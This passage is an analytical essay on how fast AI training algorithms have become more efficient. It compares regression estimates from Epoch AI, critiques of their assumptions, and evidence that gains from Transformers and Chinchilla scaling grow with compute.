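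A more serious limitation is that they counted only improvements in the worst case. If one exponential method replaced another, they recorded no effective progress, because large problems remained impractical to solve. Most of the gains in SAT and mixed-integer solvers would therefore not count, since these programs became faster on the problems people use them for but still take exponential time in the worst case. Some of the families that "barely improved" may have improved a lot in practice. AI researchers measure the compute for actual training runs, which is closer to Bixby's approach.

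### Problems with no room left

Progress on some problems stops because no better method can exist. A lower bound is a proof that every possible method needs at least a certain number of steps.

One example is the task of finding the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first method, in 1977, took n³ steps for a list of n numbers. By 1982 researchers had reduced this to n steps, a trillion-fold gain for a list of a million numbers. Any correct method has to read every number, so the number of steps cannot grow more slowly than n, and it has not improved since. The gain averages 93% a year over 1977 to 2019, although all of it came in the first five years.

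The bound is more precise for sorting by comparing pairs of items. A list of n items can be in n! different orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). Each comparison has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. A method that always works therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is 8,530 for 1,000 items. Merge sort, a standard method, never needs more than 8,977 for a list of that length, so a better method could reduce the worst-case number of comparisons by at most 5%.

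Many textbook problems are in a similar position. In *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, Liu (2021) compiled the known bounds for Sherry and Thompson's families and found that over three-quarters were already very close to optimal. In *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) cite later work that puts the share with provably optimal growth at 64%. This may explain why Sherry and Thompson found fewer improvements in recent decades than in the 1970s. Rome and colleagues also found that nearly 80% of families had never reduced the growth of their memory use, so a problem's rates of improvement for time and memory can differ.

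For hard problems, it is less settled whether faster algorithms are possible. *ETH-tight algorithms for finding surfaces in simplicial complexes of bounded treewidth* (2022) notes that nobody had proved any algorithm optimal for an NP-complete problem like SAT. A proof of this would resolve whether P equals NP. Researchers instead prove conditional lower bounds, which hold if some widely believed conjecture is true. *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction* (2022) argues that such a bound is a good reason to stop looking for a faster algorithm for now.

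This sort of analysis mostly doesn't work for machine-learning models, so researchers cannot calculate how close today's training methods are to the best possible ones, or how long a trend in training efficiency could continue.

### Whether AI training resembles the fast cases

Defenders of a fast trend can accept all this and still argue that the typical textbook problem is the wrong comparison. Hernandez and Brown observed that chess, Go, SAT, operations research and AI are all "optimization problems of interest". In each, people search a huge space for a good solution and care a lot about finding it faster. Private investment in AI start-ups also rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. If algorithms for problems of this kind have improved quickly for decades, the gains in image classification and translation seem less likely to be accidental.

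Some evidence supports the view that efficiency gains on one metric show general progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reviews earlier studies and finds that rates vary substantially between domains, but that algorithmic gains are often equivalent to doubling compute every one to two years. One of those studies compared SAT solvers over 20 years and found that new solvers on old computers solved about as many problems as old solvers on new computers. Sherry and Thompson's results on problem size also support this view, since AI developers train on very large datasets.

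However, most of the studies in that review covered problems that people had chosen to study, so they share the selection bias that Grace described. Money and demand also do not guarantee progress. Linear programming had many commercial users, and in 2012 slow linear programs still prevented solvers from solving about 2% of real-world mixed-integer problems, yet progress on its algorithms had stalled. Where progress does continue, it may depend on ever-growing effort. Hernandez and Brown cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI is similar, its rate of progress reflects rising investment as well as the nature of the problem.

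One might also object that Sherry and Thompson studied exact methods, whereas neural networks give approximate answers. Accepting a small error can greatly reduce computing time. The travelling-salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest route through a set of stops. Solving one instance with 85,900 stops exactly took 136 years of processor time, but an approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantee a route at most 1.5 times the optimal length.

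Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, examined 118 problems and found that 85 to 90% gained no noticeable speed from approximation, while several gained more than 1,000% a year. They suggest being sceptical that deep learning will find good approximations for every kind of problem. This is only indirect evidence about AI, because they counted only methods with a guaranteed limit on their error, and neural networks can be useful without one. Many of the 118 problems also had no published approximate method that Li and colleagues could analyse.

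The comparison with other heavily funded problems makes a fast rate believable for the main AI tasks, but it gives much less reason to expect the same rate on neglected tasks, or to expect any rate to last. Machine learning was one of the slow areas in Grace's 2013 survey, which described steeply diminishing gains in accuracy. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist she quoted, thought that programs for extracting facts from text had gone from about 40% accuracy to the mid-60s in 35 years, though he cautioned that the two figures were not comparable. AI Impacts, a research group that republished her findings, later added a note that progress in machine learning had since sped up. The 44-fold gain in image classification starts only a year before her report, but part of the contrast with her findings comes from the choice of measure, because she tracked accuracy rather than compute.

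## Statistical estimates from hundreds of models

Hernandez and Brown's trend for image classifiers rests on six record-setting models and one level of accuracy. Estimating a single rate from every model with enough published detail, whatever its score, would give stronger evidence of a broad trend. Researchers at Epoch AI did this first for image classifiers and then for language models, and both times estimated that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight or nine months.

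### Why one threshold is fragile

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu began with a weakness in the threshold method. Older methods can reach an easy threshold with a little extra compute, so newer methods seem to save little. But older methods may need far more compute to reach a hard threshold, or may never reach it, so the saving looks huge. Erdil and Besiroglu illustrated this with the time it took for the required compute to halve at five levels of top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which a model's first guess is right.

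| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

They concluded that the choice of threshold can change the measured rate about tenfold. Nearly all of that difference comes from the last row, where the threshold is slightly above the best result at the time without extra training data. Between thresholds of 60% and 84%, the halving time falls by less than a third. The choice of threshold therefore matters most near the current record.

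Hernandez and Brown found a 16-month halving time at AlexNet's top-1 accuracy of about 63%, twice the halving time in the first row of the table. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that Hernandez and Brown's retrained models benefited from modern software libraries, which would hide some progress. This explanation is only partly convincing, because faster libraries mostly save time and Hernandez and Brown counted operations.

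### Adding time to a scaling law

The statistical method extends the scaling law L = E + a × C^(−α) to cover methods that improve steadily. It replaces C with effective compute, C × e^(gt), where t is the number of years since some starting date and g is the growth rate of efficiency:

L = E + a × (C × e^(gt))^(−α)

Subtracting E and taking logarithms gives

ln(L − E) = ln a − α × ln C − αg × t

This equation has two slopes. The first, α, describes how quickly loss falls as compute grows among models from the same date. The second, αg, describes how quickly it falls each year among models with the same compute. Given a list of models with their losses, compute and dates, a regression estimates both slopes, and dividing the second by the first gives g. Efficiency has doubled when e^(gt) = 2, so

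doubling time = ln 2 / g

If both slopes are 0.05, for example, then g is 1 and efficiency doubles every 0.69 years, or 8.3 months.

No two models need the same score, since a weak model from 2013 and a strong one from 2022 both help to estimate the slopes. Anson Ho, who led the study of language models, describes the result in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) as an average over different thresholds. Ho adds that the method needs a lot of data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

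It also assumes that g is the same for every laboratory, year and amount of compute. Since g is a ratio, any error in α directly affects the rate.

The regression can separate the slopes for date and compute only if some models differ in date without differing much in compute. In practice, newer models have generally used more compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* mentions this problem with one of its estimates, and Gundlach and colleagues suspect that much of the apparent effect of time comes from growing compute.

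### Image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a model of this kind to about a hundred ImageNet classifiers. They used accuracy in place of loss and gave compute and training data separate terms, each of which could improve over time. They took at most three models from any one paper so that a few papers wouldn't dominate. They also left out re-implementations of older models and models designed by automated search, which excluded the EfficientNet models behind the 44-fold figure.

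The estimates were 0.154 for the compute slope and 0.159 for the yearly slope, and their ratio gives a doubling time of about 8.1 months. The published figure of nine months is the average doubling time from refitting the model to many random resamples of the data.

The 95% interval runs from 3.6 to 25.4 months, which corresponds to efficiency gains of about 10 times a year down to 1.4 times. Epoch AI points out that Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months lies inside this interval, so the two studies are consistent. The central estimate is well over twice as fast as Moore's law, but the interval also includes the 24 months of Moore's law, so the data do not quite rule out that the two rates are equal.

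The fit was also somewhat unstable, with a very different set of parameter values fitting best in 2 to 5% of the resamples. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate because they had too few early models to estimate a rate for each year, and they warned against concluding that the pace had been constant.

### Language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, applies the method to text prediction. Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) that separates the number of parameters N from the number of training tokens D:

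L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Better algorithms can make each parameter achieve more, each token achieve more, or both, so there are two growth rates, g_N and g_D. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, which means that the growth rate of effective compute is their sum:

g = g_N + g_D

The fitted slopes for parameters were 0.068 for size and 0.004 per year, and dividing the second by the first gives a g_N of about 0.06. For data, the slopes were 0.040 and 0.036, so g_D is 0.90. The sum of g_N and g_D, 0.96, implies a doubling time of 8.7 months. The published estimate, a median over resampled data, is 8.4 months, or a factor of about 2.7 per year, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

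The estimates imply that nearly all the progress came from better use of data, but this split is uncertain because neither yearly slope was statistically significant by itself. Resamples that raised one slope tended to lower the other, and only their combined effect was reasonably stable.

Ho and colleagues collected about 400 models from over 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. For 231 models, they knew the loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and their training compute spans more than eight orders of magnitude. The three benchmarks were WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. The two WikiText benchmarks share the same test articles from Wikipedia, so the study effectively covers two bodies of text.

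The study tested about 90 versions of the model and judged each by how well it predicted the loss of systems left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave a median estimate of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Changes to the preferred version mostly made little difference. Adding a floor to the loss gave 8.8 months, and allowing for differences in vocabulary gave 8.0.

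The definition of training data mattered more. Some developers train on the same text several times. When Ho and colleagues counted every pass and dropped models with an unknown number of passes, the estimate fell to 3.5 months. When they instead assumed a single pass for those models, it was 9.1 months.

The version of the model that predicted best let the slopes differ between benchmarks. Ho and colleagues preferred a version that predicted almost as well, partly because it had fewer parameters and partly because a single rate is easier to interpret. This is a reasonable statistical choice, but it means that the study assumed rather than found a common rate for Wikipedia and Penn Treebank.

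They also estimated that replacing older designs with the Transformer was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. Hernandez and Brown's comparison in translation had given a 61-fold gain. Part of that difference comes from their baseline, which was a wasteful ensemble, but it still suggests that the gain from one invention can vary a lot between tasks.

### A wider interval and a 22,000-fold total

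The interval has since widened. In the conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the halving time is still about eight months, but Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. In Epoch AI's 2026 survey of estimates, Ho lists the study's estimate as a threefold gain per year, with a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold, and attributes the wider range to updated data. Apart from the 90% and 95% labels, these are the same interval in different units, since halving every 22 months is a gain of about 1.5-fold per year and halving every 2 months is a gain of 64-fold.

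The study's most quoted total is that algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023 was equivalent to using 22,000 times more compute. The data begin in 2012, but this estimate starts in 2014 because that is the date of the earliest model with known training compute. At 8.4 months per doubling, nine years would give only about a 7,400-fold gain. Counting both 2014 and 2023 in full makes ten years and gives about 20,000-fold, close to the published figure.

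Small differences in the doubling time have large effects over a decade. Ten years of progress would amount to a gain of about 340-fold at one end of the original interval and over 100 million-fold at the other. Ho and colleagues call the total a naive extrapolation. They observed no gain of even 10,000-fold between any models in their data, though they thought such a gain was unlikely to appear there because early researchers did not train very large models.

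The paper also includes a more direct check, based on later models that matched three well-known systems with less compute. The compute needed halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's level of performance, every 5.9 months for GPT-2's and every 6.9 months for Gopher's. This method avoids the regression's time term, but each trend depends on few models. The results support a rate in the same broad range as the regression's, and they also show that the rate varies with the performance threshold, variation that the regression averages out.

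### Laboratories with unequal software

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects to the assumption that efficiency depends only on the date. Taken literally, the assumption means that Anthropic, xAI and a university group all had equally good algorithms in 2025.

Differences in software between laboratories could bias the regression, which would treat them as noise only if they were unrelated to how much compute and data each laboratory used. They are probably related, because laboratories choose how much to spend after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

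If the laboratories with the best software also use the most data, their models have low losses for both reasons. Because the regression includes data but not software quality, the estimated data slope β reflects both effects and is too steep. The rate of progress is the yearly slope divided by β, so the estimated rate is too low.

The bias can also run the other way. A laboratory with much better algorithms may release the leading model without using much data, and have no reason to use more, while its competitors may need huge datasets just to keep up. Data then looks less useful than it is, so the estimate of β is too small and the estimated rate of progress is too high. Whitfill proves that the direction of the bias depends on this correlation, as long as the correlation isn't too strongly negative, but doesn't claim to know which case is more common.

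To see how large the error could be, Whitfill took the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' study and simulated losses with progress set at 45% a year. The regression estimate was only 16.5% a year when the correlation between software quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These numbers depend on how much software quality varies between laboratories, which Whitfill had to guess.

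A second calculation suggests a much larger error. Researchers have estimated β at about 0.37 in experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate it at about 0.04. If the experimental value is right and nothing else changes, their estimated growth rate is about nine times too high. Progress would then be about 12% a year, and efficiency would double about every six years, far slower than Moore's law.

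Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and there are good reasons to doubt that unequal software explains the whole gap. Ho and colleagues' slopes imply that loss falls with roughly the twentieth root of compute, which closely matches the scaling law Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted at OpenAI in 2020. About 80% of the models with known compute lie in a range where that law and the 2022 law have fairly similar slopes, so it is hard to tell the two apart with these data.

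The comparison also mixes two kinds of curve. The curves from the experiments include a floor below which loss cannot fall, while Ho and colleagues' preferred version has none. Leaving out the floor flattens the slope for data and the yearly slope by similar proportions, so the effect mostly cancels when one is divided by the other. A ninefold error is therefore possible but looks like an extreme case. The objection still stands, and Ho calls it potentially devastating in Epoch AI's survey.

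One can partly test the assumption that developers are equally efficient by estimating a separate level of efficiency for each. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did this for major developers in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Microsoft's models got about 60 times as much out of their compute as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's got 2.3 times as much. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

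The assumption that all developers have equal software is clearly false, but estimated progress was still fast without it. Mertens and colleagues found that the efficiency shared by all developers rose 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the period they studied. The midpoints of those parts are about 19 months apart, so efficiency rose by a factor of roughly 3.5 per year.

The estimated gain was not steady, since the whole 7.5-fold improvement had appeared by the second of the three parts into which the researchers divided their period. When they restricted the data to 122 models from major developers, the gain implied by their coefficients shrank to about 2-fold and was not statistically distinguishable from no progress. Splitting those models by training compute gives a gain of about 50-fold for the half with more compute and under 2-fold for the half with less. With only 61 models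 in each half, these figures are rough, but they show how unstable a ratio of two slopes can be.

Their method also doesn't fully answer Whitfill's objection, because it assumes each developer's advantage is fixed. If a developer uses more compute on its better recipes, the bias remains. Whitfill's preferred remedy is an experiment in which researchers assign algorithms or compute at random.

### What the agreement is worth

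In Epoch AI's survey, Ho accepts most of these problems but still gives a best guess of a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% interval of only 2 to 50 times. Ho's main reason is that the different methods all show rapid progress, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The table below shows some of the estimates. One is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group. MIRI tracked how quickly the compute needed to reach particular levels of capability fell. The 60 in the title is the average, and the median is much lower.

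| Estimate | Measure of performance | Times per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy | 2.5 | 1.4–10 |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on Wikipedia and Penn Treebank | 2.7 | 1.5–64 (updated) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark scores | 6 | 2–50 |
| MIRI | Level of capability | 16 (median) | 2–200 (author's guess) |

All four central estimates are faster than Moore's law, but "several times a year" covers very different rates. Over five years, 2.7 times a year compounds to about 140-fold and 16 times a year to about a million-fold. The intervals overlap largely because they are so wide, and most of them also include a rate of 2 times a year.

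The estimates are also less independent than they look. The first two use different data on different tasks, which gives them some independence, but they share a method, and Erdil and Besiroglu worked on both. If unequal software or the steady growth of compute biases one, it could bias the other in the same direction. Ho led the second study, contributed to the third and wrote the survey. Pooling the results can obscure these links. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists the language and vision studies side by side, as growth rates of 0.99 and 0.92 a year, among its four estimates of efficiency progress.

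Ho also cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4x a year. Amodei presumably knows about unpublished improvements. But he started from Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 1.68x a year, which his team had published at OpenAI, and his figure includes savings from running models more efficiently on hardware.

The online essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a stronger objection to relying on this kind of agreement. It compares Ho and colleagues' halving time of eight months with the six months implied by Amodei's guess and the seven and a half months from a study of falling prices. It argues that the first two figures concern training, while the third concerns the cost of running models. Because the figures measure different quantities, they could match by accident, so their agreement does little to confirm any of them.

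Better support comes from evidence that doesn't rely on the time term. Hernandez and Brown retrained old models and found a halving time of 16 months. Epoch AI gives a newer example: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a standard test of knowledge, though both used the same amount of training compute. Comparing them implies progress of 2 to 5 times a year. These comparisons have their own baseline problems, but they aren't affected by differences in software across hundreds of laboratories. Together with the regressions, they make it likely that efficiency at both image classification and text prediction has improved faster than Moore's law, with a rate for language models of perhaps 2 to 10 times a year.

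Ho and colleagues also cite evidence from a third area, a 2021 study by Dorner of programs that learn by trial and error to play Atari games and control simulated bodies. The amount of experience that the best methods needed halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task and threshold. Dorner measured experience rather than FLOPs, but the result suggests that rapid improvement is not limited to photographs and text.

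These estimates do not measure progress in AI in general. The regressions need dozens of models with published sizes and scores on a benchmark that has been used for years, and few tasks outside the most popular areas of research meet that condition. Using hundreds of models instead of six therefore gives a better average for popular tasks but does not remove the selection bias that Grace described.

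## Whether the gain holds at every scale and against every baseline

The regressions assume that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt this. The language model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so progress of 10 times a year would make its methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the designs of the two models aren't very different.

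In a paper published in November 2025 and since revised, Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to two changes that save proportionally more compute in bigger training runs. If they are right, no single multiplier describes how much better today's algorithms are, and much of the apparent progress comes from larger compute budgets.

### How a gain can grow with compute

Suppose that two methods' scaling laws have the same floor E but different exponents. The older method follows

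L − E = A × C^(−a)

and the newer one follows

L − E = B × C^(−b)

where b is greater than a, so the newer method's loss falls faster as compute grows. To find the gain, take an older model with compute C and work out the compute C₁ at which the newer method reaches the same loss:

B × C₁^(−b) = A × C^(−a)

C₁ = (B/A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b)

The gain is C/C₁, which gives

G(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

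If a and b are equal, the exponent on C is zero and the gain is constant. If b is larger, the gain grows with C as long as both scaling laws hold.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a is 0.067 and b is 0.093 for the most important change they study. That makes 1 − a/b about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the older method's compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. In terms of the newer model's compute, the exponent is b/a − 1, or about 0.39, and each tenfold increase multiplies the gain by about 2.4. A million-fold increase in the newer model's compute would then make the gain about 200 times as large without any new idea.

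### Small gains from individual components

Gundlach and colleagues first looked for large gains among the changes researchers have made to the Transformer since 2017. They took a very small Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, and swapped one component at a time for an alternative. They trained each version on web text, with 20 tokens per parameter, and compared how much compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

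| Component | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function (transforms signals inside each layer) | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding (represents the order of the tokens) | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Normalisation (keeps signals within a steady range) | After each block to before it | 1.87 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Several common schedules | Under 1.05 |
| Optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) | SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |

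Together, the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, accounted for less than a 10-fold gain at this scale. They relied on other papers for changes that are hard to test in small models. The main one is mixture of experts, a design that splits part of the network into many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. They put its gain at about 2-fold, and thought that all the changes they had not tested added less than another factor of 10. The total would then be below 100-fold, compared with the regression estimate of 22,000-fold.

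Even these small gains add up to less in combination than multiplying them would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" with older versions of four components: the activation function, position encoding, normalisation and learning-rate schedule. The product of the separate gains was 3.55, but the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older type of network it replaced. There, the product of the separate gains was 21.7, but the modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient.

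They compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably perform worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much the modern engine contributes. Similarly, an old component may do badly in a modern network partly because the rest of the network doesn't suit it.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. Curves fitted across several model sizes give 1.33 and 7.9, while individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9. The 2.7 figure is not far below the predicted 3.55, but the LSTM comparison falls well short on both measures, so multiplying the gains reported in separate papers is a poor way to estimate total progress. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers proposing an improvement tend to report much larger gains than later papers that test it.

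### The switch from LSTMs to Transformers

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory of earlier tokens. A Transformer can relate each token directly to every earlier token in its input.

To see whether the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to about 20 million. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOPs, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

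The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. The two Transformers' exponents are so close that a hundred-million-fold increase in compute would change their relative efficiency by only a factor of about two. The LSTM's curve is clearly flatter. In an earlier version of the paper, the modern Transformer was 6.28 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 26 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. Epoch AI places those two comparisons at Transformer budgets of about 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 FLOPs, so the Transformer's advantage grew fourfold while compute grew 30-fold.

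Part of that growth is extrapolated. If the Transformer used 3 × 10^16 FLOPs and was 26 times as efficient, an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOPs to match it. That is roughly eight times the upper limit of the LSTM runs, so the 26-fold figure depends on extending the LSTM's fitted line beyond those runs.

Earlier studies cited by Gundlach and colleagues disagree about whether such changes affect the exponent. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that Transformers also scale better than LSTMs on speech, but Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that pure Transformers and a Transformer-LSTM hybrid improve similarly with more data.

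### Dividing compute between model size and data

The other scale-dependent change is a rule for how much to increase parameters (N) and training tokens (D) as training compute (C) grows. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. Under their rule, N grows as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text.

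In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. This is called Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained to demonstrate it. Later studies traced the error in the older rule partly to the small models used to derive it.

Gundlach and colleagues did not test this change by experiment. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law is correct and derived a formula for how much compute the new rule saves:

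| Compute under the older rule (FLOPs) | Gain from the newer rule |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6 |
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 |

The two rules give almost the same result around 10^19 FLOPs and diverge at larger scales. Someone who compared them only at 10^19 FLOPs would conclude that the newer rule was no improvement, although it saves a factor of seven in a run 10,000 times as large. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this is partly why the correction took until 2022. The mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs.

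### Extrapolating to the largest models

Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to the largest training runs of each year. In the latest version of their paper, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, which is a doubling every 11 months.

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. They contribute a factor of about 1,270, and everything else contributes a factor of about 2.7, which is the product of 1.33 from the four newer components and 2 from mixture of experts.

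The regression's 22,000-fold estimate is still 6.5 times as large as the other estimate. Better training data, better ways of dividing text into tokens and many small improvements could explain the difference, but so could errors in either estimate.

In an earlier version of the paper, the estimated gain was 6,930-fold for the same period, with 89% from scale-dependent changes, and 21,400-fold by 2025. The estimate for 2012 to 2023 has since halved, but the share from scale-dependent changes is almost the same. The claim that a few scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain therefore looks much more reliable than any particular total.

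Two accounts of the same history differ sharply on how much the Transformer contributed. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which uses a regression, attributes about 20% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale to the Transformer, equivalent to nearly two years of progress. The earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper put the share at about two-thirds. The regression estimate might be too low, as the study acknowledges, if the Transformer also made it easier to use more compute productively.

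Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from August 2026, uses the earlier figures to calculate the efficiency gain if compute budgets had not grown. At a constant 10^18 FLOPs, efficiency would have improved 155-fold from 2017 to 2025 instead of 21,400-fold, doubling every 13 months instead of every 7.

Even the 13-month rate comes almost entirely from the switch to Transformers. The other changes Gundlach and colleagues count improved efficiency less than 3-fold at that scale over eight years, a doubling time of more than five years. On these figures, a university group that already used Transformers in 2017 and never got a bigger budget would have seen algorithms improve far more slowly than Moore's law.

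### One series of models, two rates of progress

A gain that grows with compute also makes the measured rate depend on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how fast a developer's algorithms would appear to improve if it trained the same modern mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and only increased the budget at the usual pace.

Across the series of models, the efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by 63% a year. The exponents alone imply roughly this rate, since a budget that grows fourfold a year multiplies the gain by 4^0.39, or about 1.7. Every model is twice as efficient as a dense Transformer, which has no separate experts, so the gain over that baseline grows by 0% a year.

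After five years, the comparison with LSTMs would show a further 11-fold improvement, even though the developer had used the same algorithm throughout. Both calculations are correct, but only the comparison with the dense Transformer shows whether this year's methods are better than last year's.

The figure of 0% is probably too low. It assumes that mixture of experts always saves a factor of 2, but Forethought points to two studies that found larger gains that grow with compute. The estimated gain is 7-fold at 10^22 FLOPs in one study and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other. If either is right, the models in the example would also improve against dense Transformers. This supports the view that gains depend on scale, and it weakens the claim that little of importance has happened since Chinchilla, because mixture of experts would then be a third large scale-dependent change.

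The problem reaches beyond the measurement of past progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate. They note that economists usually model AI capability as

capability = A × T

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. This is effective compute under another name. Researchers can rarely observe A, so they calculate it as capability divided by T, which credits algorithms with whatever compute does not explain.

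Cunningham and colleagues argue that this model is wrong because past improvements have favoured large training runs. As an extreme alternative, they propose

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose that T is 10. Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability under either model, from 50 to 100. Raising A again, to 100, gives a capability of 1,000 under the usual model, but under the alternative it stays at 100 until somebody provides more compute.

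Under the alternative, the usual calculation can mislead. If A is already larger than T, capability is T², and dividing by T gives an apparent algorithm quality of T. Measured algorithmic progress then rises in proportion to compute, even if nobody improves the algorithms.

Nobody claims that reality is this extreme, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest why the evidence may exaggerate the dependence on compute. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large training runs because they expected their budgets to keep growing. If budgets stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve small runs. The slow progress at small scale would then partly reflect what researchers chose to work on, so it would be a poor guide to what they could achieve with fixed compute.

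Cunningham and colleagues say the evidence shows "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong. That seems too strong for language models at the largest scales, where nobody has run the comparison. They also acknowledge the problem with the A × T assumption but keep it in their own main calculation.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest extrapolation in Gundlach and colleagues' argument is from experiments below 10^18 FLOPs to training runs of up to 10^23. Their lines fit the data very closely within the range they tested, but this is little evidence about whether the lines stay straight for another five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI points out that the way the gains depend on scale could itself change with scale, and reports that the project had little compute for larger tests.

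Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the gap between the two exponents by making the gap 25% larger or smaller. When they kept the loss at 10^16 FLOPs at its measured value, the total for 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed only the exponent, which also changes the curve's implied losses within the tested range, the total ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold.

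The narrower range is more reasonable because it fits the measurements better. Over 11 years it corresponds to a gain of between 1.8 and 2.6 times a year, so the annual rate is much less uncertain than the total. But the 25% test is arbitrary and doesn't correspond to any particular probability. Scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every version.

A badly tuned LSTM would also distort the result. Gundlach and colleagues followed a strong recipe from 2017, but they had to adapt it because it was meant for small datasets. Removing dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, a large improvement from changing one setting. They also tried LSTMs with two layers, which did worse than those with one.

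Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers. They accept that better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap with Transformers or even change the scaling exponent. As a precedent, they note that researchers long believed SGD was much worse than newer optimisers for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that removed most of the difference.

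Some evidence also suggests that progress at small scale has been faster than the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. That is at a fixed and fairly low level of performance, and the starting point was already a Transformer. The components that Gundlach and colleagues tested fall far short of explaining this gain.

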